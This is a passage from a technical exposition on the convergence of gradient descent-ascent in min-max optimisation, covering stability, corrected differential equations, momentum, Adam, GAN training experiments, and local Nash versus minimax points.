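GDA can converge to an unstable critical point, but only from exceptional starting points. For f = x² + y², one update multiplies x by 1 − 2η and y by 1 + 2η. If η is below 1, the iterates converge to the origin only if they start on the line y = 0, and a random starting point in the plane has probability zero of lying on that line.

*The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* proves this in general. If ∇f is Lipschitz with constant L and η < 1/L, the set of starting points from which GDA converges to any unstable critical point (one with ρ > 1) has measure zero. The proof has three steps.

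1. The Jacobian of the map is invertible everywhere. No eigenvalue of J exceeds L in absolute value, so |ηλ| < 1 and 1 − ηλ cannot be zero. The map is then locally one-to-one and does not squash a region of positive volume into a thinner set.
2. By the centre-stable manifold theorem, each unstable point has a neighbourhood with a special surface in it, and any sequence of iterates that stays in the neighbourhood forever must lie on that surface. Its dimension is the number of eigenvalues with |1 − ηλ| ≤ 1. At least one eigenvalue is larger, so the surface has zero volume.
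3. Iterates that converge to the point eventually stay in the neighbourhood, so they reach the surface after finitely many steps. The starting points that reach it after exactly k steps have zero volume, because the map is locally invertible. Countably many neighbourhoods cover all unstable points, and a countable union of sets of zero volume has zero volume.

The result rules out certain limits but does not guarantee that the iterates converge. On xy, the only critical point is unstable, and GDA diverges from every other starting point. In the quartic example, the iterates circle the only critical point at a positive distance.

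"Unstable" also refers to the map at the chosen η, so the theorem can exclude the point GDA is supposed to find. For the quadratic with a = c = 1 and b = 10, 1/L is about 0.0995, but the origin is stable for the map only when η is below about 0.0198. With η = 0.05, the theorem applies and the origin is unstable. GDA then diverges from every other starting point, although the origin is the only solution and every path of the flow converges to it.

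The same paper tested GDA on a polynomial in two variables with several critical points. Of 10,000 random starts, 78% converged to a local Nash point and 19% to a stable critical point that is not a local Nash point. None converged to an unstable point, and the remaining 3% did not converge. The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment, because the gradient of such a polynomial is not Lipschitz on the whole plane. In a test with ten variables, built to have a local Nash point at the origin, 79.3% of the random starts reached that point.

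### Eigenvalues measured in GANs

GAN researchers use the eigenvalue test to analyse training methods, as in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025). In practice, how small the step must be depends on where the eigenvalues of real networks lie.

Mescheder and colleagues measured them in 2017 on a small problem. The data came from eight Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 0.01 and centres spaced evenly around the unit circle. The generator and the discriminator each had four hidden layers of 16 units, and the generator received 16-dimensional Gaussian noise. Over 20,000 steps of simultaneous updates, the generator kept jumping between the eight clusters.

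They compared this with their own method, consensus optimisation, which replaces F by F + γJᵀF for a positive weight γ. The extra term is γ times the gradient of ½|F|², so the updates also push both players' gradients towards zero. At a critical point the new field has the Jacobian J + γJᵀJ. The matrix JᵀJ is symmetric, and positive definite if J is invertible, so it acts like additional curvature in every direction. At a local Nash point, all eigenvalues of the new Jacobian then have positive real part, even if those of J are purely imaginary.

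For the quadratic with a = c = 1 and b = 10, JᵀJ is 101 times the identity. Setting γ = 0.1 moves the eigenvalues from 1 ± 10i to 11.1 ± 10i. With the best step size in each case, reducing the distance to the equilibrium tenfold then takes about 6 steps instead of 463. Each step takes more computation, because the extra term requires differentiating through the gradients.

On the eight Gaussians, consensus optimisation with γ = 10 converged smoothly to the target distribution. After training, most eigenvalues of the original Jacobian lay very close to the imaginary axis, where plain GDA needs extremely small steps. The eigenvalues of the modified field's Jacobian lay clearly to the right of the axis, in the sign convention used here.

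However, the measurements do not fully explain the failed run, because both runs used RMSProp, an optimiser that divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its recent size. Its update map is therefore not z − ηF(z), and the map's Jacobian is not I − ηJ. Mescheder and colleagues analyse a simplified version that divides all entries by the same number, √(β + ε), where β is a running average of |F|² and ε is a small constant. At a critical point β is zero, so the method behaves like GDA with step size η/√ε. With their learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a common choice of ε, 10⁻⁸, the step size would be 1. The real optimiser rescales each entry separately, which can also change the directions of the eigenvectors and the signs of the eigenvalues' real parts.

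On images, consensus optimisation trained several networks on which simultaneous and alternating updates did poorly, but it worked poorly with a standard architecture that used batch normalisation and became less stable in deeper networks. Mescheder and colleagues also warn that a large γ can stabilise unstable critical points. For f = x² + y², any γ above 1/2 makes the origin stable, although the second player would do better by moving away from it.

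Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, extended the measurements to larger networks. They trained GANs on a mixture of two Gaussians, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, using two losses for each. Gradient descent with the full dataset gave unstable results on the Gaussian mixture, so they used the extragradient method there and extragradient combined with the Adam optimiser for the images.

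Their trained networks generally had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts. With the loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended for the generator, the complex eigenvalues clustered near the imaginary axis. With a Wasserstein loss and a penalty on the discriminator's gradient, they spread further to the right, which would permit larger steps. Most of the end points appeared to be stable for the flow. A few had eigenvalues with negative real part, but their generators performed about as well as those at the stable points. The end points were not local Nash points, because the generator's own loss had directions of negative curvature there.

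Berard and colleagues computed only the eigenvalues with the largest absolute values, because finding all of them would have taken too much computation. The largest eigenvalues are enough to reveal strong rotation, and also instability if one has a clearly negative real part. They cannot establish stability, because a smaller eigenvalue could still have a negative real part.

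## Differential equations that keep the effect of the step size

Eigenvalues give the exact step-size limit of GDA, but only near a critical point, and the flow is the same for GDA and other algorithms with the same continuous-time limit. A corrected differential equation helps with both problems. It adds terms in η to the flow so that its solutions stay closer to the iterates. Numerical analysts call this backward error analysis. They look for a nearby equation that the method follows more closely, instead of measuring how far the method strays from the original equation.

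### Matching a single step

Suppose the corrected equation is dz/dt = −F(z) + ηG(z), with G still to be found. Its solution after a time η should agree with one step of the algorithm up to the terms in η². By Taylor expansion,

z(η) = z + η dz/dt + (η²/2) d²z/dt² + O(η³).

The first derivative is −F + ηG. The second is JF plus terms of order η, so

z(η) = z − ηF + η²(G + ½JF) + O(η³).

A GDA step is exactly z − ηF, which has no η² term, so G = −½JF. The extragradient method uses F at the trial point, where F(z − ηF) = F − ηJF + O(η²). Its step is therefore z − ηF + η²JF + O(η³), and G = +½JF. The proximal point method uses F at z_next, which differs from the trial point only by order η², so it has the same G. The corrected equations are

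- dz/dt = −F − (η/2)JF for GDA
- dz/dt = −F + (η/2)JF for the extragradient and proximal point methods.

Lu derived these equations in a general framework. For any smooth algorithm that leaves z unchanged when η = 0, matching each additional power of η determines one more correction term. The equation with terms up to η^r, which Lu calls the O(s^r)-resolution equation (s is the step size), has a one-step error of order η^(r+2). Over a fixed time, the equations above have an error of order η², compared with η for the flow.

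Lu conjectures that under suitable conditions the whole series converges and reproduces the algorithm exactly. When F is linear, the series for GDA is that of a logarithm:

dz/dt = (1/η) log(I − ηJ) z = −Jz − (η/2)J²z − (η²/3)J³z − …

It converges if η|λ| < 1 for every eigenvalue λ of J. Some limit on η is unavoidable, because a GDA step with large η can map two different points to the same point, which a smooth flow cannot do.

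*A unified high-resolution ODE framework for first-order methods* extends Lu's construction to methods with momentum, which add a multiple β of the previous movement to each step. These methods keep moving even when the gradient step is zero, so Lu's assumption fails for them. The extension treats position and velocity as separate variables and uses √s as the step size, but it requires β to approach 1 as s goes to zero.

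The same paper tests the correction on f = x⁴ + xy − y² over 20 units of time. It uses the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which is the same as alternating GDA for the function xy. With a step size of 1/256, the first correction lowers the accumulated error from 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁶. Halving the step size halves the error of the uncorrected equation and quarters that of the corrected one.

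### A modified objective

Writing out the blocks of JF shows that the corrected equation for GDA is itself the flow of a minimax problem, with the objective

f̃ = f + (η/4)(|∇x f|² − |∇y f|²).

The first player descends f̃ and the second ascends it, so each tends to reduce the size of its own gradient and increase the size of the other's. For the extragradient and proximal point methods, the added term has the opposite sign.

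For f = xy, the modified objective is xy + (η/4)(y² − x²). This is the coupled quadratic with b = 1 and a = c = −η/2, so a finite step acts like a slightly wrong curvature for both players. The equation predicts that the distance from the origin grows as e^(ηt/2) for GDA and decays as e^(−ηt/2) for the other two methods. Starting at distance 1, the results are:

| Algorithm | Actual distance, η = 0.1, T = 100 | Predicted | Actual distance, η = 0.5, T = 10 | Predicted |
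|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | 144.8 | 148.4 | 9.31 | 12.18 |
| Extragradient | 0.0069 | 0.0067 | 0.125 | 0.082 |
| Proximal point | 0.0069 | 0.0067 | 0.107 | 0.082 |

The extragradient and proximal point methods first differ in the η² correction. On xy, according to Lu, this correction changes the rotation speed from 1 to 1 + 2η²/3 for the extragradient method and to 1 − η²/3 for the proximal point method. For η = 0.3, these formulas give 1.06 and 0.97, and the methods' actual speeds are 1.061 and 0.972.

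The first correction also led to a new algorithm. For f = xy, JF = −z, which points straight at the solution, so Lu proposed the Jacobian method, z_next = z + ηJF, which drops the rotating term −F. The method suits only problems with strong coupling. For f = x²/2 − y²/2, JF = z, and the method moves away from the solution.

Corrected equations can also describe behaviour that no eigenvalue test covers. For f = xy + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4, the correction adds approximately ηR to the rate of change of R, the squared distance from the origin. The quartic terms reduce R, and the two effects balance on the circle R = 2η/3, where the GDA iterates settle.

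### Where the prediction fails

For a linear F, the corrected equation for GDA replaces each eigenvalue λ of J by λ + (η/2)λ². The coupled quadratic with a = c = 1 and b = 10 has λ = 1 ± 10i, so the real part of the new eigenvalues is 1 − 99η/2, which gives a predicted step-size limit of 2/99 ≈ 0.0202. The exact limit is 2/101 ≈ 0.0198. For step sizes between the two limits, the equation predicts convergence but GDA diverges. At η = 0.02, for example, it predicts that the distance to the equilibrium halves about every 3,500 steps, but the distance actually doubles in that time. Including the η² correction gives a predicted limit of 0.0194, slightly below the exact one.

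When |Im(λ)| > Re(λ), the first correction gives a step-size limit of 2 Re(λ)/(Im(λ)² − Re(λ)²). This is always too large, because the exact limit has a plus sign in the denominator, but the two nearly agree if the imaginary part is much larger than the real part. If the imaginary part is no larger than the real part, the corrected equation predicts convergence at every step size. It therefore gives no limit for b = 1 or b = 0, where the exact limits are 1 and 2. It also wrongly predicts convergence at every step size for the extragradient method on xy, which diverges for η > 1 because its factor of 1 − η² + η⁴ then exceeds 1.

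Even with small steps, the equation is accurate only for a limited time. Its error bound, like the one for Euler's method, grows exponentially with the time T. For GDA on xy with η = 0.1, the predicted distance from the origin is 2.5% too large at T = 100 and 12 times the true distance at T = 10,000.

The method also needs a smooth f, so it doesn't strictly apply to networks with ReLU units, whose output max(0, u) has a kink at u = 0. Suppose x appears in f only through the term |x|. Away from the kink at x = 0, the slope in x is 1 or −1 and the derivative of that slope is zero, so the correction vanishes. The corrected equation brings x to zero, but the iterates generally end up jumping between two points η apart.

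### Alternating updates

In alternating GDA the second player uses x_next, and expanding its gradient around x gives

y_next = y + η∇y f − η²f_yx∇x f + O(η³).

Matching this with the Taylor expansion leads to

dx/dt = −∇x[f + (η/4)(|∇x f|² − |∇y f|²)]

dy/dt = ∇y[f − (η/4)(|∇x f|² + |∇y f|²)].

The first player's equation is the same as before. The second player now tends to reduce both players' gradients, whereas under simultaneous updates it increases the first player's gradient.

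For f = xy, the velocity is (−y + ηx/2, x − ηy/2). The correction pushes x outwards and pulls y inwards equally strongly, so the two effects cancel over a full turn. The algorithm itself is the linear map

x_next = x − ηy, y_next = ηx + (1 − η²)y,

whose determinant is (1 − η²) + η² = 1. It therefore preserves areas, whereas the simultaneous map enlarges them by a factor of 1 + η².

An area-preserving map can still send points to infinity, but a conserved quantity prevents this here. Using y_next = y + ηx_next and x = x_next + ηy in turn,

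x_next² + y_next² − ηx_next y_next = x_next² + y y_next = x x_next + y² = x² + y² − ηxy.

For η below 2, the level curves of this quantity are ellipses, so the iterates circle the origin. With η = 1, they repeat exactly after six steps: (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) and back to (1, 0). The corrected equation conserves the same quantity, but its solutions circle the origin at a slightly different speed.

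With curvature, the alternating iterates can converge. For the coupled quadratic, the determinant of the alternating map is (1 − ηa)(1 − ηc), which does not contain the coupling b, so the long-run rate per step does not depend on b as long as the eigenvalues are complex. For a = c = 1 and b = 10, the iterates converge for η below 2/11, about nine times the limit for simultaneous updates. The corrected equation predicts a limit of 2/9.

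### Averages of the alternating iterates

The average of the alternating iterates converges to the solution of xy, even though the iterates themselves never reach it. Each step changes x by −η times the current y, so the sum of the y values over T steps is (x_0 − x_T)/η. This sum stays bounded because the iterates stay on an ellipse, so the average of y shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The same argument works for x.

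Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, prove a corresponding result for games such as rock-paper-scissors. Each player chooses a probability for every action, and the payoff is bilinear in the two lists of probabilities, with a payoff matrix B. After every update, the algorithm projects the player's list back onto the valid probabilities, so the iterates can hit a boundary. The main theorem has two assumptions:

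- The game has an interior equilibrium, in which every action has positive probability.
- The step size η is at most p/‖B‖, where p is the smallest probability in that equilibrium and ‖B‖ is the largest singular value of B.

The duality gap of the averages, which is the total the players could gain if each switched to a best response, is then at most (9 + 4η‖B‖)/(ηT). In rock-paper-scissors, p is 1/3 and ‖B‖ is √3, so η can be up to 0.192. At that largest step size, the bound is about 54/T, so roughly 5,400 steps are enough to bring the gap below 0.01.

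The proof uses an energy equal to the squared distance from the equilibrium minus η times the payoff, the counterpart of x² + y² − ηxy. The energy falls when an iterate hits the boundary and otherwise stays constant. In rock-paper-scissors, the iterates first lose energy at the boundary and then circle in the interior. Without an interior equilibrium, the energy can rise. In that case, Nan and colleagues prove the 1/T rate only for starting points close to an equilibrium, with η at most 1/(2‖B‖).

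They also ran both versions for a million steps with η = 0.01 on random games, the largest with 60 actions for one player and 120 for the other. The averages of the alternating iterates converged at a rate of about 1/T, while simultaneous updates did not converge.

### Conditions for convergence and cycling

Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems*, use the corrected equations to find conditions for local convergence. For GDA, both of these matrices must be positive definite at the critical point:

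f_xx + (η/2)(f_xx² − f_xy f_yx) and −f_yy + (η/2)(f_yy² − f_yx f_xy).

These are the players' own curvatures in the modified objective, so the condition requires the point to be a strict local Nash point of f̃. The sign in front of η/2 changes for the extragradient method, so coupling hinders GDA but helps the extragradient method. For alternating GDA, Grimmer and colleagues measure distance with ellipses instead of circles, because its iterates follow ellipses on bilinear problems. If f has five derivatives with suitable bounds, convergence of the corrected equation implies convergence of the algorithm for small enough steps.

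The paper describes the conditions as almost necessary, but this applies to a strict notion of convergence in which the chosen distance shrinks from the start. For f = x²/2 + xy, the second matrix is −η/2 and the condition fails at every step size, even though GDA converges for all η below 1.

Grimmer and colleagues trained a very simple GAN on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The generator only shifted random noise, and the discriminator was a single logistic unit. With η = 0.2 and batches of 10 images, GDA spiralled outwards, alternating GDA settled into a cycle, and the extragradient method converged. They also added a quadratic penalty of strength α for each player, which adds α to both curvatures. As α increased, GDA first cycled and then, between α = 0.4 and 0.6, changed to converging.

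A two-dimensional version, in which both the data and the noise are 1 or −1 with equal probability, is less convincing. The paper reports that GDA begins to converge at α ≈ 0.26872. But for the objective as printed, the curvatures at the solution are a = α and c = α + 1/2 and the coupling is 1/2, so GDA already converges without a penalty. The corrected equation gives exactly the reported threshold when c = α − 1/2, so the calculation seems to have used the wrong sign for the discriminator's curvature.

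Another example applies the extragradient method to p(x) + αxy − p(y), where p(x) = (x + 3)(x + 1)(x − 1)(x − 3). At the origin each player's own loss curves the wrong way, with second derivative −20, but strong coupling can still make the point stable for this method. With η = 0.002, the corrected equation predicts that this happens when α exceeds 143. In the experiment the iterates switched from a cycle to convergence at about 165, and the eigenvalues of the extragradient map itself give a threshold of 162. These eigenvalues show that the origin becomes unstable again above about 451, which the corrected equation does not predict.

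### Drift in two-player training

Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, derive the first-order correction in the step size for two players with any pair of losses, under both simultaneous and alternating updates. They call the difference between the algorithm and the flow discretisation drift, and split it into self terms, which involve only a player's own update, and interaction terms, which involve the other player's. In a minimax problem with simultaneous updates, the interaction terms increase the size of the opponent's gradient.

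One of their examples, with a misprinted sign fixed, is the coupled quadratic with a = c = 0.09 and b = 1. The flow converges, but at η = 0.2 simultaneous updates diverge, multiplying the distance to the equilibrium by about 1.002 per step. Alternating updates converge at the same step size, with a long-run factor of 0.982 per step. The corrected equations predict both outcomes.

Adding a penalty to each player's objective can cancel the interaction terms. The first player minimises f + (η/4)|∇y f|², and the second maximises f − (η/4)|∇x f|². This is symplectic gradient adjustment with weight w = η/2. For f = xy, it cancels most of the divergence, so each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + η⁴/4 instead of 1 + η². This factor is still greater than 1, so convergence requires a larger penalty.

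Rosca and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with generators and discriminators that had millions of parameters. They used the original GAN objective, in which both players share one f, and plain stochastic gradients without momentum. They tried four learning rates from 0.001 to 0.05 for each player, with five random seeds, and compared the best 10% of models by Inception Score, which rates the clarity and variety of generated images.

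Simultaneous updates did substantially worse than alternating ones, and also did worse than a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which combines several gradient evaluations to follow the flow more accurately. With the interaction terms cancelled, simultaneous updates reached the same peak score as Adam, about 7.5, but took more iterations and varied more between seeds.

However, cancellation did not help at every learning rate. Switching between simultaneous and alternating updates also made little difference with the generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommend, so how much drift matters depends on the losses.

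### Heavy-ball momentum

Heavy-ball momentum changes the update to

z_(k+1) = z_k − ηF(z_k) + β(z_k − z_(k−1)).

In minimisation, a positive β often speeds up convergence and permits longer steps. Feng, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games*, find a different pattern in minimax problems. They keep β fixed between −1 and 1, and their corrected equation uses the modified objective

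f/(1 − β) + η(1 + β)/(4(1 − β)³) · (|∇x f|² − |∇y f|²).

The first term shows that momentum makes the method move 1/(1 − β) times as far per step. The second shows that a larger β also strengthens the drift. The early steps depend on the initial momentum, so the approximation applies only after about 4 log η/log |β| steps, or about 175 steps for η = 0.01 and β = 0.9.

When rotation dominates, the predicted step-size limit is the one for GDA multiplied by (1 − β)²/(1 + β), which decreases as β grows. The effect is large for the coupled quadratic with a = c = 1 and b = 10:

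| β | Predicted limit on η | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.0909 | 0.0826 |
| 0 | 0.0202 | 0.0198 |
| 0.5 | 0.00337 | 0.00333 |

Feng and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small η, their equation converges fastest locally at a positive β, so negative momentum is not always better. At such small η the drift matters little, and the longer movement per step helps.

On bilinear problems, simultaneous heavy ball diverges for every β. With alternating updates on xy, the corrected equation gives a growth rate of βη/(1 − β)³, so the iterates converge when β is negative and η is small. Gidel and colleagues had already proved this convergence directly for the algorithm. Feng and colleagues also state a formula for the gain from alternation when curvature is weak and steps are small, but it is too large by a factor of two. On xy with β = 0, alternation lowers the growth rate from η/2 to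 zero, a reduction of η/2, but the formula gives η.

The first correction gives a modified objective, but higher-order corrections may not. *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that, even for ordinary minimisation, the more accurate equations for heavy ball are not, in general, gradient flows of any modified loss.

Feng and colleagues also trained GANs on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.0002 and a batch size of 64. Smaller momentum and alternating updates each led to smaller average gradients during training and better Fréchet Inception Distances. However, these runs used Adam, which the heavy-ball equation does not describe.

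### Adam

*Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* (Feng, Ou and Wang, 2026) derives a corrected equation for Adam. Adam keeps a running average of each gradient entry, with memory factor β, and another of its square, with memory factor ρ. It divides the first by the square root of the second plus a small constant ε.

At a critical point the gradients vanish, so this division becomes multiplication by 1/√ε for every entry. The Jacobian of Adam's corrected vector field is then a quadratic polynomial in the Jacobian J of GDA:

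J_Adam = (1/√ε) [J + η(1 + β)/(2√ε(1 − β)) · J²].

It has the same eigenvectors as J, and each of its eigenvalues follows from one eigenvalue of J. The factor ρ does not appear, so it has no effect on local stability. When rotation dominates, the step size must satisfy

η < 2√ε (1 − β) Re(λ)/((1 + β)(Im(λ)² − Re(λ)²)).

The paper also derives the algorithm's exact limit on the learning rate. In the example with λ = 1 ± 10i, with β = 0.9 and the common choice ε = 10⁻⁸, the predicted limit is 1.06 × 10⁻⁷ and the exact limit is 1.05 × 10⁻⁷. A typical learning rate of 0.0002 is about 1,900 times larger. With these settings Adam could not settle at the solution, because dividing by gradients close to zero makes its steps too long.

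Lowering β raises the limit, as it does for heavy ball. Feng and colleagues conclude that Adam diverges on bilinear problems for every choice of parameters. Their eigenvalue argument proves that the solution repels nearby iterates, but not that the iterates grow without bound.

Away from critical points, where ε is negligible, the drift is proportional to

K = (1 + β)/(1 − β) − (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

When K is positive, each player tends to increase the other's gradient, as in the drift of GDA, but the gradient is now measured by the sum of its absolute entries. A smaller β or a larger ρ lowers K. With the common values β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.999, K is −1,980, so the interaction term reduces the other player's gradient instead. At these values and a learning rate of 0.0002, the equation's error bound applies only after about 17,000 steps, because the weight of old gradients in the average of squared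 gradients decays slowly.

Feng and colleagues tested the predicted effects on CIFAR-10 and on the larger images of STL-10, using two network architectures for each and a learning rate of 0.0002. They varied β with ρ fixed at 0.9, and ρ with β fixed at 0. In every combination, a smaller β or a larger ρ gave smaller average gradients, and runs with smaller gradients tended to have higher Inception Scores. The experiments changed β and ρ rather than the drift alone, so they do not establish that smaller gradients caused the higher scores.

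## Unequal step sizes and which stable points solve the minimax problem

A stable critical point attracts GDA, but it may not solve the problem min over x, max over y of f. Whether it does depends on which of two definitions of a local solution is used. At a local Nash point, neither player can gain from a small move while the other stays fixed. Jin and colleagues' definition of a local minimax point accounts for the order of play, in which x moves first and y responds.

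### Local minimax points

A point (x\*, y\*) is a local minimax point if there are a number δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) → 0 as δ → 0, such that for every positive δ up to δ₀, all x within δ of x\* and all y within δ of y\*,

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max of f(x, y′) over all y′ within h(δ) of y\*.

The first inequality means that y\* is a local maximum of f when x is fixed at x\*, as in the definition of a local Nash point. The second is weaker than its Nash counterpart because y can be adjusted after x changes, and f only has to be at least f(x\*, y\*) at the best nearby y. The function h lets y move further than x did, as long as both distances shrink to zero together. With h = 0 the definition reduces to that of a local Nash point, so every local Nash point is also a local minimax point.

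The second-order test follows from working out y's answer. Suppose f_yy is negative definite at a critical point and x moves by a small vector u. To leading order, the best response moves y by −f_yy⁻¹ f_yx u, and f then changes by

½ uᵀ(f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx)u.

The matrix in brackets is called the Schur complement. A critical point is a strict local minimax point if f_yy is negative definite and the Schur complement is positive definite. Since f_yy⁻¹ is then negative definite, subtracting the second term can only add upward curvature. Strong coupling between x and y can therefore make the Schur complement positive definite even when f_xx is not.

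For the coupled quadratic (a/2)x² + bxy − (c/2)y², the test is c > 0 and a + b²/c > 0. Multiplying the second condition by c gives D > 0, where D = ac + b² is the determinant of J.

### Nash or minimax as the target

The order of play matters only in some games. If f is convex in x and concave in y, min-max and max-min are equal by the classical minimax theorem, under mild conditions on the domain. They are also equal for any continuous f on closed and bounded sets if both players may randomise. For general f and deterministic choices, they can differ.

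The argument for Nash points is that they do not depend on which player moves first. If neither player sees the other's choice before committing, the first player has no reason to expect a particular response, so a point that depends on such a response is a poor prediction of how the game will end.

The argument for minimax points is that, according to Jin and colleagues, y responds to x in GANs and adversarial training. A generator should then do well against the discriminator that best detects its output, whereas at a Nash point the generator cannot improve against one fixed discriminator. Minimax points can also exist where Nash points do not. The earlier example sin(x + y) has no local Nash point, but every point with x + y = π/2 is a local minimax point, because a change in y can cancel any change in x and restore the value to 1.

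A solution of the global minimax problem may not be a local minimax point. Jin and colleagues give the example f = 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. At x = 0 the second player has two best choices, y = π and y = −π. Increasing x raises the maximum near π, and decreasing x raises the one near −π, so the worst case for the first player is smallest at x = 0. The points (0, π) and (0, −π) therefore solve the global problem. But the slope of f in x at these points is ±0.2π, so they are neither critical points nor local minimax points, and GDA cannot come to rest there.

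This cannot happen if, for every x, all local maxima in y are global and f curves strictly downwards around them. Under this assumption, which is strong for a discriminator network, a global solution is also a local minimax point.

### Stable points that are not local Nash points

*The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, by Daskalakis and Panageas, contains a simple example of a stable point that is not a local Nash point:

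f = −x²/8 + 0.6xy − y²/2.

This is the coupled quadratic with a = −1/4, b = 0.6 and c = 1. The Jacobian J has trace 0.75 and determinant 0.11, so its eigenvalues are 0.55 and 0.2 and the origin is exponentially stable for the flow. The origin is not a local Nash point, because the first player could lower f by moving in either direction while y stays at zero.

The origin is, however, a strict local minimax point. The best response to x is y = 0.6x, which gives f = 0.055x², so any move by the first player away from x = 0 raises f once the second player has responded. Daskalakis and Panageas say the origin is not a "local min-max" point because they use that term to mean a local Nash point.

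A stable point can also fail to solve the minimax problem. One example is the origin of f(x, y) = x² + 2xy + y²/2, the earlier quadratic with a = 2, b = 2 and c = −1, which belongs to a family from Mazumdar and colleagues. With x fixed at 0, y = 0 minimizes f instead of maximizing it. For every x, f is unbounded above in y, so the minimax problem has no solution.

The origin does solve the max-min problem, where y moves first and x responds. The best response to y is x = −y, which leaves f = −y²/2, and this is largest at y = 0. Such a point is called a local maximin point. Its strict test swaps the roles of x and y, so f_xx must be positive definite and f_yy − f_yx f_xx⁻¹ f_xy negative definite. For the coupled quadratic, this means a > 0 and D > 0.

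With one variable per player, every exponentially stable point is of at least one of these two kinds. Stability requires a + c > 0 and D > 0, so at least one of a and c must be positive. The point is a strict local minimax point if c > 0, a strict local maximin point if a > 0, and a strict local Nash point if both are positive.

The proof breaks down with more variables, because different directions can be of different kinds. Jin and colleagues show this with a function that, in its simplest form, is

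f = x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + y₁²/2 − x₂²/2 + 2x₂y₂ − y₂².

The flow splits into two independent games, one in (x₁, y₁) and one in (x₂, y₂). Each game's Jacobian has trace 1 and determinant 2, so the origin is exponentially stable and GDA converges to it. But the objective has a minimum in y₁ and a maximum in x₂ there, so the origin is neither a local minimax point nor a local maximin point.

### The step-size ratio

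So far both players have used the same step size, although the minimax problem treats them differently. Let x keep the step size η and let y use τη, where τ > 0 is the step-size ratio:

x_next = x − η∇x f, y_next = y + τη∇y f.

The critical points stay the same. The Jacobian of the new field, J_τ, has block rows

(f_xx, f_xy) and (−τf_yx, −τf_yy).

Changing τ is equivalent to changing the units of y. If y = √τ·w, then GDA with equal steps on f(x, √τ·w) moves w by η√τ∇y f, and so moves y by τη∇y f. All the earlier results therefore apply with f_yy multiplied by τ and f_xy by √τ. A strict local Nash point remains one in any units, so it is stable for the flow at every τ. Other critical points can gain or lose stability when the units change, so whether they attract GDA with equal steps depends partly on how the problem is scaled.

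Take a function in which x has the wrong curvature and the coupling makes up for it:

f = −(a/2)x² + bxy − (c/2)y², with a, c > 0 and b² > ac.

The origin is a strict local minimax point. J_τ has trace τc − a and determinant τ(b² − ac). The determinant is always positive, so the flow is stable exactly when the trace is negative, which means τ > a/c. At τ = a/c the eigenvalues are purely imaginary and the flow circles the origin. When τ < a/c, x moves away from the origin faster than the update to y can bring it back. The threshold is 1/4 for the example from Daskalakis and Panageas, so equal step sizes (τ = 1) were enough.

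For x² + 2xy + y²/2, the origin behaves in the opposite way. The trace is 2 − τ and the determinant is 2τ, so the origin is stable for τ < 2 and unstable for τ > 2, when the second player moves fast enough to escape the minimum in y.

In the four-variable example, the first pair is stable for τ < 2 and the second for τ > 1/2, so the point that solves neither problem attracts the flow only for ratios between 1/2 and 2.

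No single ratio suits every function. For any chosen ratio τ, Jin and colleagues construct −x² + 2xy/√τ − y²/(2τ), whose origin is a strict local minimax point but is stable only at ratios above 2τ. Rescaling the four-variable function in the same way makes its origin stable at any chosen ratio.

### What remains stable at large ratios

These examples suggest that a large enough τ keeps the minimax points and removes the rest. Jin and colleagues prove this, with one exception:

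- Every strict local minimax point is exponentially stable for the flow at all sufficiently large τ.
- If a critical point is exponentially stable at arbitrarily large τ, it is either a strict local minimax point or a point where f_yy is singular (has a zero eigenvalue).

The reason is that when τ is large, y reaches its best response before x has moved noticeably, and then tracks that response as x changes. The first player in effect descends the function max over nearby y of f(x, y), whose matrix of second derivatives is the Schur complement. As τ grows, one group of eigenvalues of J_τ approaches the eigenvalues of the Schur complement, and the others grow like τ times the eigenvalues of −f_yy. For large enough τ, all have positive real part if the point passes the strict minimax test, and at least one has negative real part if f_yy or the Schur complement has an eigenvalue of the wrong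 sign.

A zero eigenvalue of the Schur complement needs no separate exception. If the Schur complement maps some nonzero vector w to zero, then J_τ maps (w, −f_yy⁻¹f_yx w) to zero, so the point is not exponentially stable at any τ.

The exception for singular f_yy covers several kinds of point:

| f | Flow at the origin | Type of point |
|---|---|---|
| xy | circles at every τ | local Nash |
| x²/2 + xy | stable at every τ | local Nash, not strict |
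| x²/2 + xy + y⁴/4 | stable at every τ | local maximin, not minimax |

The last two functions have the same J_τ, with trace 1 and determinant τ, so no eigenvalue test can distinguish them. In the third function, the point is a minimum in y, and it stays stable however large τ becomes. Increasing τ does make the point harder to find. Averaging over one turn of the rotation suggests that, for large τ, the region from which the flow converges extends only about 1.15/τ in x and 1.15/√τ in y.

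A singular f_yy is expected in neural networks. If a continuous family of parameter settings gives the same discriminator, f is constant along that family and f_yy has a zero eigenvalue.

### Finite thresholds

*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, by Fiez and Ratliff, proves that if f_yy and the Schur complement are both invertible, a critical point is exponentially stable for all τ above some finite τ\* if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. It also proves that a point stable at τ = 1 that is not a strict local minimax point becomes unstable when τ exceeds some finite τ₀.

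Much of the result that these thresholds exist already follows from the theorem of Jin and colleagues, because "at all sufficiently large τ" means above some finite value for each point. The paper nonetheless presents the result as the answer to an open question. Its larger advance is a method for computing τ\*.

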